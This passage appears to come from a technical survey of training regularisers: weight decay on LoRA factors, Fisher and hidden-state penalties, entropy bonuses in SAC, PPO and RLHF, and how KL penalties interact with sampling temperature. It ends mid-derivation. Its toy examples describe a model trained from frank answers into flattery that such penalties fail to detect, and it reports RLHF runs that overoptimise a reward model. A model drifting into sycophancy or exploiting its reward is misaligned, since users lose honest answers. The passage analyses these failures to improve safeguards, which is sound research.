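Developers often fine-tune a model by freezing a weight matrix W₀ and training an addition to it. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the addition is a product BA of two thin matrices, which together contain far fewer numbers than W₀. For any invertible matrix G of the right size, replacing B with BG and A with G⁻¹A leaves the product unchanged. For example, if A and B are single numbers equal to 1 and G is 10, the product stays 1, but the sum of the factors' squared norms rises from 2 to 100.01.

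Weight decay on the factors still constrains the product BA. The smallest penalty that any factorization of BA can have is 2‖BA‖₊, where ‖·‖₊ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. The singular values are the amounts by which the matrix stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions. The penalty is smallest when each factor's singular values are the square roots of BA's, so that each factor's squared norm equals the nuclear norm of BA. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (2024) proves that training reaches this balance exponentially fast, and that the weight-decay and nuclear-norm penalties have the same local minima. For LoRA, the limit on rank also remains, as *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima* (2024) notes.

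The base model corresponds to BA = 0, so decay on an adapter pulls the model towards its base, which ordinary weight decay does not do. But the penalty also favours updates concentrated in a few directions, whether or not they change the model's behaviour less. For example, an update with singular values 1 and 1 has the same sum of squared entries as one with singular values 1.41 and 0, but its nuclear norm is 2 rather than 1.41.

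Developers can penalise the ordinary size of the update directly. *Initialization and Regularization of Factorized Neural Layers* (2021) applied the squared norm to the product instead of the factors and got better image classifiers. *GPart* (2026) replaces the two factors with a map that preserves lengths, so weight decay on the trainable parameters penalises squared distance from the base weights. This removes the ambiguity within the adapter, but the penalty still measures distance between weights.

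Penalizing the nuclear norm may also help where ordinary weight decay has no effect. Li (2026), in *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers*, trained a two-layer transformer with normalized queries and keys on addition modulo 97. Once the network has memorized its training examples, the task gradient vanishes. Ordinary decay then shrinks all the singular values of a matrix by the same proportion, and normalization cancels the change. Nuclear-norm decay subtracts the same amount from each singular value, so small ones disappear and the function changes. Trained on 40% of the examples, the network with nuclear-norm decay passed 95% test accuracy within 3,000 steps, while the one with ordinary decay stayed below 50%.

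The nuclear norm still does not constrain the optimum. Shrinking a scale-invariant matrix sends its nuclear norm to zero as well, so the representation cost is still zero, and the benefit must come from the path that training takes. Li also cautions that the evidence comes mainly from one task, without enough repeated runs to rule out chance. Ordinary decay did succeed when it was strong and the network had more training data.

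### Distance between hidden states

Another option is to penalise changes in hidden states, the vectors that a network computes between its input and its output. But different hidden states can produce the same outputs. In a language model, the probability of the next token y in context x is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where f(x) is the last hidden state and g(y) is a vector of weights for that token. Multiplying every f(x) by an invertible matrix changes no probability if every g(y) is multiplied by the inverse transpose of that matrix. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, review a theorem that if two models assign the same probabilities and their vectors span the whole space, those vectors can differ only by this kind of transformation.

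Suppose the base model, which answers frankly nine times in ten, chooses between frankness and flattery using only one hidden number h and one output weight g. The log-odds of frankness are h·g = 2.2, with h = 2.2 and g = 1. If training changes these to h = 22 and g = 0.1, behaviour stays the same, but the penalty, which is the squared change in h, is about 390. If training keeps h and changes g to −1, the model flatters nine times in ten and the penalty is zero. Freezing g prevents the second case, because the log-odds can then change only if h changes.

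Two models with nearly the same output probabilities can have very different hidden states. Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of models that become nearly certain of the same token in every context. The KL divergence between their output distributions tends to zero, but no linear map relates their hidden states. A penalty on hidden states can therefore discourage changes that hardly affect the output.

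*How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) observed a similar mismatch during supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model's hidden states kept moving away from the base model's, even while some measures of the fine-tuned model's behaviour partly recovered. *Safety Anchor* (2026) found that a small distance between hidden states did not guarantee that safety was preserved.

A narrower penalty targets a direction in the hidden states that researchers have linked to safety. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) adds the squared movement along this direction, averaged over selected layers, to the training loss. The penalty does not apply to movement at right angles to the direction, so the model can still learn. However, the protection depends on how completely the direction captures the behaviour and on whether later layers keep using it the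 same way.

### A metric that transforms with the weights

Fisher–Rao length is invariant because its matrix changes with the parameterization. Developers can make any other squared length invariant in the same way, by writing it as δᵀGδ and replacing G with J⁻ᵀGJ⁻¹ when new coordinates have Jacobian J. If an engineer stores v = 10w₁ in place of w₁, the coefficient on the squared change in v is a hundredth of the original coefficient on the squared change in w₁.

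Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, show that any metric G gives invariant results if the code transforms G along with the parameters. This includes ordinary Euclidean distance. Its matrix is the identity in the original coordinates, so people leave it out of their formulas and then forget to transform it.

This protects a penalty when someone changes the coordinates used to describe the weights, but it does not help when several weight settings give the same function. (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are different points in the same space. If G was Euclidean in the original coordinates, they stay 9.04 apart in every coordinate system. Kristiadi and colleagues distinguish the two problems and leave the second to future work. Solving it requires a metric derived from the model's outputs.

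### Fisher-weighted penalties

The Fisher information matrix F is such a metric. For a small weight change δ, ½δᵀFδ approximates the KL divergence, so developers can use it as a penalty. *SAFE-DRIFT* (Jung, Pandia and colleagues, 2026) uses it to limit the average of KL(π_ref‖π) over a chosen set of prompts. The best-known penalty of this kind is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which protects earlier tasks while a network learns new ones. Unlike a direct KL penalty, EWC does not require running the base model throughout training.

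As an example of where the approximation fails, suppose the two-weight network predicts a normal distribution with mean f(1) and variance 1, and its base weights are (1, 1), so the base mean is 1. For positive w₁, the KL divergence in either direction is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². Every entry of F at the base weights is 1, so the Fisher penalty is ½(δ₁ + δ₂)². Many implementations keep only the diagonal of F to save memory, which changes the penalty in this example to ½(δ₁² + δ₂²).

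| New weights | Mean output | KL divergence, in nats | Fisher penalty | Diagonal Fisher penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 1.1) | 1.21 | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4.5 | 2 | 1 |
| (10, 0.1) | 1 | 0 | 32.8 | 40.9 |
| (4, −2) | −8 | 40.5 | 0 | 9 |

The full Fisher penalty is accurate for the small change in the first row. In the third row, the penalty is large even though the behaviour doesn't change, and the last row is a silent failure. Along the line (1 + t, 1 − t), the Fisher penalty is always zero while the mean output is 1 − t². The model can therefore reach any mean output below 1 without a penalty, including large negative ones. Gradient descent starting from exactly (1, 1) would not move along this line, because the output's derivative along the line is zero there, but noise that makes the weights unequal could start it moving.

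SAFE-DRIFT addresses this by also limiting the ordinary length of the weight change. The best update under both limits is proportional to −(F + αI)⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of the target loss and α sets the strength of the length limit. For small enough changes, a Fisher budget of ρ nats then bounds the average rise in the probability of any chosen set of bad outputs by about √(ρ/2), or ten percentage points when ρ = 0.02. The exact bound also includes an error term that grows with the cube of the allowed length.

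The added term αI, called damping, is ordinary squared distance, so it brings back the dependence on coordinates unless the code transforms it. Large networks can hardly avoid damping because, as Kristiadi and colleagues note, F is singular when a network has more weights than it needs, so some directions have zero length under F.

Keeping only the diagonal of F fixes the earlier problem with rescaling, but the penalty still changes when the stored coordinates mix weights. The penalty for doubling the slope is 0.17 whether the base model is stored as (1, 1) or (10, 0.1), because the entries of F change to compensate. But if the engineers stored w₁ + w₂ and w₁ − w₂ instead, the diagonal penalty in the table's last row would fall from 9 to 0. The matrix G in a LoRA adapter can mix weights in this way.

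Weighting by F still appears useful in practice. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) found that it worked significantly better in continual learning than penalizing all weight changes equally.

A Fisher penalty can also vanish because of how programmers estimate F. F is defined as an average over outputs sampled from the model, but many programs use the squared gradients of the training loss, which approach zero as the model fits its data. *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) reports that when the developers estimated F after convergence, the EWC penalty was about one ten-thousandth of the data loss and had no effect, so they estimated F at the tenth pass through the data. In the two-weight example, F as defined would not depend on how well the model fitted the data.

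### Fixing the scale

A more direct fix is to choose one weight setting from each family of equivalent settings. Van Laarhoven's reset to norm 1 does this for normalized layers. For ReLU networks, Terin penalizes the squared difference between the logarithms of each unit's incoming and outgoing weight norms. Any function these networks can compute with nonzero weights can also be computed with balanced weights, for which this penalty is zero, so by design the penalty doesn't restrict the network's behaviour at the optimum.

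Although the penalty has zero representation cost, it still affected training and could increase error. In Terin's small regression task, a strength of 0.2 kept training stable at a learning rate of 0.02, where the unpenalised network was unstable, but validation error was higher, at 0.568 compared with 0.521. A weaker penalty of 0.05 made no clear difference to the error, while a strength of 0.5 raised it from 0.517 to 0.63, with wide variation between runs.

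Engineers often treat the parts of a network with large gradients as important, but rescaling the weights can change the gradients without changing the function. In the two-weight network at x = 1, the output's gradients with respect to w₁ and w₂ are both 1 when the weights are (1, 1), but 0.1 and 10 when they are (10, 0.1). Kim proves that if each attention head can be rescaled separately and its gradients are nonzero, suitable rescalings can produce any ranking of the heads by gradient size without changing the function.

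Kim then rescaled trained language classifiers and checked that their predictions stayed the same. Across 66 tests on individual layers, the median overlap between the three highest-ranked heads before and after rescaling was one in three. The largest effect came from removing the lowest-ranked 15% of heads from a sentiment classifier. The two versions each lost 22 heads, 18 of which were the same, and their accuracies were 50.92% and 94.84%. The rescalings were deliberate, but even mild ones changed which heads the method removed.

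Balancing the norms of each matrix pair before computing gradients made the selections identical in every test. Kim points out that the shared selection could still damage accuracy, so making the same selection in different coordinates does not show that a score measures importance. For adapters, Kim derives a gradient score that is the same for every invertible G. Balancing with a single scale factor cannot guarantee this.

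Making a measure invariant to one symmetry may leave it sensitive to others. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (Petzka, Kamp and colleagues, 2019) multiplies a measure of the loss's curvature by a layer's squared norm. The result does not change when whole layers are rescaled, but it does change when single neurons are rescaled, which requires another measure. Similarly, balancing a model before measuring its distance from the base weights removes differences of scale, but not differences from swapping hidden units.

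### Penalising the outputs

These weight symmetries don't affect a penalty on output probabilities, because equivalent weight settings give the same probabilities. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, adding a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning generally reduced unwanted changes in behaviour in two model families, and more so at higher coefficients.

Such a penalty applies only to the inputs on which developers compute it. Zhao and colleagues construct weight changes that exactly preserve a two-layer block's outputs on a given batch but can change its outputs on other inputs. If the block has more hidden units than the batch has inputs, one unit can change while others compensate on that batch. With 4,096 hidden units, 512 inputs and outputs per layer, and a batch of 256 examples, the weights can move in about 3.9 million independent directions without changing the block's outputs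 on that batch. Drawing new prompts at each step makes it much harder for training to keep moving the weights in such directions, but behaviour on kinds of prompt that never appear remains unconstrained.

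## Entropy bonuses: units, action spaces and duplicate outcomes

An entropy bonus also depends only on a model's outputs, so rescaling the weights cannot change it if the outputs stay the same. Developers add α times the policy's entropy to the reward, which discourages the policy from settling on a single action. The coefficient α, known as the temperature, sets how much reward the policy should give up for randomness. The bonus needs no reference model, which saves compute, but this also makes its size depend on the units of the actions and on how many labels the software has for equivalent outcomes.

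### Target entropy and units

*Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains robot controllers to maximise reward plus α times entropy at every step. A good value for α, the temperature, depends on the scale of the reward, which differs between tasks, and on how far the policy has improved, so the paper adjusts α automatically. The user sets a minimum for the policy's average entropy, and training raises α when entropy is below this target and lowers it when entropy is above. The paper's target is minus the number of action dimensions, for example −6 for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still gives the same rule.

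A target entropy of −1 nat requires as much randomness as a uniform distribution over an interval of width 1/e, about 0.37. Haarnoja and colleagues squash every action into the range from −1 to 1, so that interval covers 18% of the range. In other units, the same target corresponds to a different fraction of the range. Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon (2024), in *Decoupling Regularization from the Action Space*, object that the rule counts the action dimensions but ignores their size. For one action between −0.005 and 0.005, the highest possible entropy is ln 0.01 = −4.6 nats. (The paper prints −2, which is the base-10 logarithm.) No policy can reach −1, so α grows without limit. For one action between −1000 and 1000, a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.09 already meets the target, so the target hardly constrains the policy. The log would show the policy at its target entropy even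 though its actions were almost fixed.

They propose a target that is a weighted average of two entropies: that of a uniform choice over the whole range, with weight 0.77, and that of a uniform choice over a width of 0.001, which they regard as deterministic in practice, with weight 0.23. They chose 0.77 to give results similar to the old rule's on the range from −1 to 1. The last two columns of the table show how much of the range a uniform choice must cover to meet each target.

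| Action range | Highest entropy, in nats | Share of range for a target of −1 | Share of range for the new target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.005 | −4.61 | unreachable | 59% |
| ±0.1 | −1.61 | unreachable | 30% |
| ±1 | 0.69 | 18% | 17% |
| ±4 | 2.08 | 4.6% | 13% |
| ±1000 | 7.60 | 0.02% | 3.6% |

The new target is reachable in every row and varies much less, but it still depends on the units because the width stays at 0.001 when the range changes. Defining the width as a fixed fraction of the range would make the last column constant.

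Mohammadpour and colleagues compared the two rules on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robot tasks. When they limited actions to ±0.1, the old target could not be reached, the temperature became very high and learning failed. With a range of ±4, the two rules performed similarly because both temperatures were extremely low. A simpler remedy is to compute the entropy while actions are still between −1 and 1, and convert the actions to physical units afterwards. Some recent SAC training, as in *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026), lowers the target over time, but the targets still have units.

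Units can matter even when α is fixed. In SAC, the value of an action includes the entropy at later steps. Expressing a one-dimensional action in millimetres instead of metres adds ln 1000 = 6.9 nats of entropy at every step, which adds 1.4 to the reward per step if α = 0.2. If reaching the goal ends the episode, this extra reward favours policies that take longer to get there. If all episodes have the same length, every policy gains the same total, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

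### Entropy before and after a squash

Many controllers draw a number from an unbounded Gaussian and then squeeze it into the range that a motor or muscle accepts. Programmers can measure entropy before or after this step. *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that this choice changes what the policy learns.

Suppose the policy draws a latent action u with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the robot executes a = (tanh u + 1)/2, which always lies between 0 and 1. The entropy of u is

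H(u) = log σ + ½ log(2πe)

This formula doesn't contain μ, so a bonus on H(u) has no gradient with respect to the mean. Its gradient with respect to log σ is always 1, so it pushes the policy toward more noise, however noisy the policy already is.

By the change-of-variables formula, H(a) equals H(u) plus the average of log(da/du). Here da/du is ½(1 − tanh²u), and the derivative of its logarithm is −2 tanh u. Changing μ moves every sampled u by the same amount, so

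∂H(a)/∂μ = −2 E[tanh u]

The average of tanh u has the same sign as μ, so a bonus on H(a) lowers positive means and raises negative ones, pulling the executed action towards the middle of its range. The gradient with respect to log σ becomes 1 − 2σ²E[1 − tanh²u]. When μ = 0, this gradient is zero at σ ≈ 0.87 and negative for larger σ, because more noise would concentrate actions near the two bounds.

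Suppose σ = 0.1 and training moves μ from 0 to 3. The latent entropy H(u) stays at −0.88 nats, but the standard deviation of tanh u falls from 0.1 to 0.001 and its entropy falls from −0.89 to −5.5 nats. The policy has gone from moderate, slightly varied commands to nearly constant ones at the upper limit, and a log of H(u) alone would not show this change. The KL divergence between the two policies is 450 nats whether one computes it before or after the squash.

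SAC measures entropy after squashing the actions. Implementations of proximal policy optimization (PPO), another common training algorithm, often measure it before, although the Brax software library does not. He et al. encountered the issue in MyoLeg, a simulated skeleton that walks using 80 muscles. An off-the-shelf PPO policy, which clipped its Gaussian actions to the allowed range, put 89.07% of muscle commands within 5% of fully off or fully on. Muscle physics did not explain this, since the figure was still 87.38% when they bypassed the muscles' delayed response and 88.73% when they made the muscles relax as quickly as they contract.

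The researchers then recalculated the share of commands near a limit on the same states. It was 83.83% with the noise removed, and 77.51% with the noise kept and the means moved to the centre. Either the means or the noise alone would have put most commands near a limit, and 82.12% of the means were outside the allowed range.

The main experiment used tanh instead of clipping and compared three versions that differed only in the entropy bonus. Each version was trained with three random seeds for about 145 million steps, and any bonus had a coefficient of 0.001. The table's middle columns give the share of commands within 5% of a limit, and the return is the total reward per episode.

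| Entropy bonus | Near a limit | Near a limit, noise removed | Near a limit, means centred | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent, H(u) | 71.42% | 60.72% | 51.80% | 13,829 |
| None | 29.76% | 25.67% | 1.53% | 16,011 |
| Executed action, H(a) | 18.83% | 11.62% | 2.43% | 15,539 |

The latent bonus made the executed commands far more extreme than they were with no bonus. Part of this effect is direct, because the bonus keeps the noise high. The means also moved outwards, even though the bonus has no gradient with respect to them. A plausible reason is that a noisier policy needs larger means to produce the same average command. The measured gradients agreed with the derivation, in that the executed-action bonus pulled essentially every mean inwards and the latent bonus had zero gradient on the means.

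He and colleagues repeated the comparison on Dog-Stand, a simulated dog with 38 actions, using a separate PPO implementation. The shares near a limit were 45.57% with the latent bonus, 23.64% with no bonus and 5.26% with the executed-action bonus. The order was the same for every seed. For the placement of the means, it also held when all policies were scored on the same states and when the margin was anywhere from 1% to 10%. Commands jumped from one extreme to the other 4.7 times a second with the latent bonus, compared with 0.06 times a second with the executed-action bonus.

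Measuring entropy after the squash centres the means, but so does penalizing the mean directly. In Dog-Stand, with no entropy bonus, a penalty on μ² left 1.60% of means near a limit and a penalty on tanh²μ left 0.09%, compared with 1.91% for the executed-action bonus. The policy with the μ² penalty had almost the same distribution of means as the policy with the executed-action bonus, but its noise was a little over half as large and its return was 465, compared with 594. The experiment does not establish that the lower noise caused the lower return.

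Return alone would not have shown which policy was extreme, because the highest return came from training without a bonus in MyoLeg and from the executed-action bonus in Dog-Stand. These results come from simulations with three seeds per condition, one bonus coefficient and a noise level that did not vary between states, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. The missing gradient on the mean, however, follows from the entropy formula for any Gaussian whose σ does not depend on its mean.

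Entropy measured after the tanh squash can also stay nearly constant while the policy changes. *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) splits this entropy into the Gaussian's entropy and the contribution of tanh. In HumanoidStandup, a simulated task of getting to one's feet, some training settings made the Gaussian noisier, which raised its entropy, but also pushed actions closer to the limits of tanh, which lowered the tanh term by a similar amount. The total therefore stayed close to that of ordinary training.

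A bonus on H(a) pulls the policy towards a uniform distribution over the allowed range, so it also does not preserve the base model's behaviour. If the base model correctly used full force in an emergency, the bonus would pull the new model away from doing so.

### Duplicate routes

Discrete actions have no units, but entropy depends on how many actions there are. *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) gives (1 + α ln A)/(1 − γ) as an upper bound on the value that SAC can assign to a state when rewards are at most 1. Here A is the number of actions and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With 300 actions and α = 0.2, the entropy term in the bound is 1.14, more than the largest possible reward.

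Some of those actions may be duplicates, which raise entropy just as a second spelling of the frank answer did. In tasks with several steps, duplicates also affect where the policy goes, as Mohammadpour and colleagues show with a small example. Picture a robot that can leave a building directly or enter a corridor with n identical doors to the outside. Both options earn the same reward r, and there is no further reward in the corridor. Inside it, the best policy under an entropy bonus chooses evenly among the doors, which gives an entropy of log n and makes the corridor worth α log n. The probability of leaving directly is therefore

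exp(r/α) / [exp(r/α) + exp((r + α log n)/α)] = 1/(n + 1)

The robot leaves directly half the time when there is one door, but only 1% of the time when there are 99, even though the extra doors change nothing outside the building. Both r and the temperature α cancel, so no choice of temperature changes these probabilities.

If leaving directly earns Δ more reward, the robot does so with probability 1/(1 + n·exp(−Δ/α)), so lowering the temperature α helps. But with 99 doors, Δ = 1 and α = 0.25, the robot still takes the worse route 64% of the time. The better route is more likely only if Δ exceeds α log n, so the temperature must be lower when there are more duplicates.

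Loops can keep the robot from leaving at all. Suppose every step carries a 1-point penalty, and at each step the robot can take one exit or any of n loops back to where it stands. Without a bonus, it should exit at once. With α = 0.4 and no discounting, the optimal policy exits with probability 1 − n·exp(−1/0.4) at each step. That is 92% for one loop and 1.5% for twelve, in which case the robot takes 67 steps on average to exit. With thirteen loops, choosing uniformly among them adds a bonus of 0.4·ln 13 = 1.03 points per step, which exceeds the penalty, so the value of looping forever is infinite.

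Mohammadpour and colleagues observed this on a grid where an agent had to travel from one corner to the opposite one, losing 1 point per step. In d dimensions the agent had 2d actions, one in each direction along each axis. They used α = 0.4 and a discount factor of 0.99. The agent took a very long time to reach the goal above six dimensions. Choosing evenly among the 12 actions in six dimensions earns an entropy bonus of 0.99 points per step, slightly less than the 1 point lost. With the 14 actions in seven dimensions, the bonus is 1.06 points, so the agent gains more than it loses by wandering.

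Extra entropy at later steps can mislead a policy even when every state has the same number of actions. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025) tested a version of SAC that learns values with and without the entropy bonus, and uses the values without the bonus wherever the two differ strongly. On a simulated vehicle and a simulated quadrotor, this mostly corrected ordinary SAC's behaviour.

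### Dividing by the range

Mohammadpour and colleagues divide the temperature in each state by the regularizer's range there, the gap between its highest and lowest possible values, so that the effect doesn't grow with the number of actions. For entropy, the range is the logarithm of the number of actions. Every state with more than one action can then contribute at most α, however many actions it has. In the corridor example, the robot leaves directly with probability 1/3, whether there are two doors or a thousand.

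Even with the correction, adding a second identical door lowers the probability from 1/2 to 1/3, because with one door there is no choice in the corridor and therefore no bonus. Further doors have no effect. The correction also doesn't fix duplicate actions within one state. If two actions are equally good and the software lists one of them twice, the policy gives the three labels equal probability at any temperature, so the duplicated action gets 2/3 of the total.

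The correction helped in experiments. On the grid, the corrected method stayed close to the shortest path. On the control tasks with a fixed temperature of 0.25, it did at least as well as the standard method and often better, although both remained sensitive to the scale of the actions. In another experiment, a policy learned to build drug-like molecules from fragments, with the number of available fragments varying from step to step. The uncorrected method favoured states with many options. The corrected method achieved a higher median reward throughout training than both the uncorrected method and GFlowNets, a method designed to sample varied high-reward objects.

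A fixed fraction of the maximum entropy may still be too high a target when there are many actions. With 300 actions, half of the maximum is 2.9 nats, the entropy of an even choice among 17 actions. If only three of the 300 are good, a policy has to pick a bad one about a quarter of the time to reach that target. When a policy sets several controls at once, the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of controls, as Flavin and Sen (2026) note in *Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces*.

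### When a reference removes the problem

Replacing the entropy bonus with a KL penalty changes the value of the corridor from α log n to

α log Σ π_ref(door)·exp(0/α)

This is zero for any number of doors, since the reference probabilities add up to one. The review version of *Decoupling Regularization from the Action Space* (2023) lists this value formula for a uniform reference, and lists the range of that KL penalty as the logarithm of the number of actions, the same as for entropy. The problem here therefore comes from the entropy bonus rewarding the policy for entering a state with many options, not from its large range. A KL penalty never adds reward, because its lowest value is zero.

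The reference must still assign sensible probabilities to the two options at the start. A reference that is uniform at each step gives the corridor a total probability of 1/2, while one that is uniform over complete routes gives it n/(n + 1). The table shows how often the robot leaves directly under each method.

| Method | 1 door | 9 doors | 99 doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | 50% | 10% | 1% |
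| Entropy bonus divided by its range | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| KL penalty, reference even at each step | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| KL penalty, reference even over routes | 50% | 10% | 1% |

A reference distribution that counts each duplicate as a separate outcome reproduces the bias exactly. It removes the bias only if it divides an outcome's original probability among the duplicates, so that their total stays the same when someone adds more.

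The new policy must also divide its probability in the same way, as with the two spellings of the frank answer. If the reference chooses evenly among 99 doors and the new policy always uses the nearest one, the penalty includes an extra ln 99 = 4.6 nats whenever the robot enters the corridor. When the doors are equally good, the optimal policy avoids this extra penalty by matching the reference's proportions. If the reward favours one door even slightly, choosing that door more often than the reference does increases both the reward and the penalty, even though the choice of door may not matter to anyone.

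### Tokens, wordings and meanings

A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of many thousands, nearly all of them wrong in a given context. Suppose one token earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. Under an entropy bonus with α = 0.1, the optimal policy picks the right token 41% of the time with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, but only 15% of the time with 128,000. Under a KL penalty of the same strength, extra tokens make almost no difference as long as the base model gives them almost no probability.

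A target for entropy per token also depends on the tokenizer. Suppose a model's distribution over replies has an entropy of 20 nats, and each reply corresponds to a single token sequence. If the replies are 40 tokens long, the average is 0.5 nats per token. With a larger vocabulary, the same replies take 25 tokens and the average rises to 0.8. A minimum of 0.6 would make training add randomness in the first case but not in the second, although the distribution over replies is the same in both.

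Paraphrases are duplicate outcomes for a language model, like the identical doors. Suppose the earlier base model, which answers frankly nine times in ten, has 10 ways to word the frank answer and 1,000 ways to word the flattering one. The reward model gives every frank wording 1 point and every flattering wording 0. With an entropy bonus and α = 0.5, the optimal policy is frank only 7% of the time, because flattery has a hundred times as many wordings. With a KL penalty towards the base model and β = 0.5, it is frank 98.5% of the time. The base model's probability of flattery is already a total over all the flattering wordings, so the number of wordings doesn't affect this result.

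Longer replies have more possible wordings, so an entropy bonus on the whole reply favours padding. Each additional token with k equally acceptable choices adds α log k to the bonus. Mohammadpour and colleagues mention a similar tendency in molecule design, where earlier researchers had set entropy-regularized learning aside partly because it was biased towards larger molecules. Dividing the bonus by the reply's length removes the incentive to pad.

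Developers could instead measure entropy over meanings, by grouping replies that say the same thing and adding up their probabilities. The entropies are related by

H(text) = H(meaning) + average H(wording, given the meaning)

Suppose the base model has one wording for each answer, so that both H(text) and H(meaning) are 0.33 nats. After training, the model always flatters, in 100 equally likely wordings. H(text) has risen to 4.6 nats, while H(meaning) has fallen to zero. A penalty on lost meaning entropy would be positive because the frank answer has disappeared, but a penalty on lost text entropy would be zero.

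To measure entropy over meanings, a person or another model must decide which replies mean the same thing. A coarse grouping might put a frank review and a tactful evasion together, so that a change from one to the other doesn't affect the entropy. If the grouping is too fine, paraphrases count as different outcomes again, and a policy trained against it could earn the bonus through differences no reader would notice. Even with a perfect grouping, the entropy would not reveal the earlier swap between frankness and flattery.

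### Entropy bonuses in preference training

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested whether an entropy bonus could replace the KL penalty in RLHF. They trained Pythia language models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion weights to summarise Reddit posts. They subtracted the usual β·log(π/π_ref) from the reward model's score in one set of runs, and (β/length)·log π, a length-normalized entropy bonus, in the other. They then measured how often GPT-4o-mini judged the model's summary better than a reference summary.

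The smaller model won 30 to 35% of comparisons before this training. With the entropy bonus and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which works well for KL-penalized training, it overoptimized the reward at every bonus coefficient tested. At a tenth of that learning rate, training was more stable and the results were reasonably strong. But the model still won about 50% of comparisons with the coefficient set to zero, so the improvement did not come from the bonus.

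The larger model never beat its starting point with the entropy bonus, even at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸. With a KL penalty, it did well at a rate twenty times higher over the same number of steps. Tightening PPO's limit on each update, by reducing the clipping parameter from 0.2 to as little as 0.0001, did not prevent the failure.

Entropy rose in the runs that overoptimized, while in the good runs it declined and then stayed stable. A developer who took high entropy as a sign that training was going well would have picked the wrong runs. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that a KL penalty lowers the effective reward of replies that are unlikely under the reference model, while an entropy bonus does not. The formula for the bonus is consistent with this, since without length normalization it is a KL penalty whose reference gives every token sequence of the allowed length the same probability.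 Almost all such sequences are gibberish that the reward model was never trained to score.

In the entropy runs, the KL divergence from the original model grew almost linearly. The two model sizes ended at nearly the same divergence, yet only the larger one collapsed, so divergence alone did not predict collapse. One of the tracked KL-penalised runs still overoptimized because its coefficient was different. The experiments used small models on one task with an automated judge, and the link between entropy and overoptimization is only a correlation.

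Reversing the sign of the entropy bonus, so that it penalised high entropy, prevented overoptimization in the smaller model at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. In the larger model, the penalty was either strong enough to stall learning or too weak to prevent overoptimization.

The same objective can work when the model does not generate its own training replies. Çağatan and Akgün prove that SimPO, a popular method that learns from a fixed set of preferred and rejected replies without a reference model, corresponds to an entropy bonus with a length-dependent temperature. They think the fixed data and a required margin between preferred and rejected replies partly substitute for a reference model. SimPO still needed a low learning rate on their task. The smaller model overoptimized at 10⁻⁶ whatever the margin, but performed much better at 2 × 10⁻⁷.

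## KL penalties and the way outputs are sampled

The KL divergence between two distributions is the same in every coordinate system, but a KL penalty applies only to the two distributions that the code compares, and a training run involves more than two. The base model and the new policy each assign probabilities to replies. The software that generates the replies may sharpen those probabilities, exclude unlikely tokens, round differently or use weights that are several updates old. After training, users may get replies generated under other settings.

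The label "KL" in a training log can refer to different pairs of models. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation for the TRL library defines its logged value as the mean KL divergence between the current policy and the reference model. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead penalises movement away from the policy that generated the current batch of replies. This keeps each update small but, like repeatedly resetting the reference model, doesn't limit the total distance from the base model.

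### Temperature

Most software for generating text has a temperature setting T, which is different from the entropy coefficient α, also called temperature. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. Temperatures below 1 shift probability towards tokens that were already likely. Greedy decoding, the limit as T approaches 0, always picks the most probable token.

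Suppose that for some prompt the base model answers frankly with probability 0.6 and flatters with probability 0.4, and that training reverses these numbers.

| Temperature | Base model is frank | Trained model is frank | KL(π‖π_ref), in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 0.081 |
| 0.7 | 64% | 36% | 0.163 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 0.312 |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 1.7% | 3.92 |
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% | infinite |

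Both models have the same weights in every row. With β = 0.1, a penalty computed at temperature 1 subtracts only 0.008 points for this change, yet users who get greedy replies would always see the new answer instead of the old one. Greedy decoding can also hide a change. If training lowers the probability of a frank answer from 0.9 to 0.51, the divergence at temperature 1 is 0.49 nats, six times as large as for the first change, but the greedy reply stays frank.

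A small KL divergence at temperature 1 guarantees little about behaviour at temperature 0.1. The data-processing inequality does not rule out a larger divergence there, because it covers operations on outcomes, such as merging them, while temperature changes their probabilities. Developers who know the deployment temperature can generate training replies at that temperature and apply it to both models before computing the penalty. This fails for greedy decoding, where the divergence is zero when the models agree on the top token and infinite when they disagree, so it has no useful gradient.

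### Truncation and negative estimates

Many samplers also exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If the training code ignores this truncation, its estimate of KL(π‖π_ref) can be negative, even though a true KL divergence cannot be.

The usual estimate is the average of log(π/π_ref) over generated tokens. If the sampler draws them from a distribution q instead of π, the average tends to

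E_q[log(π/π_ref)] = KL(q‖π_ref) − KL(q‖π)

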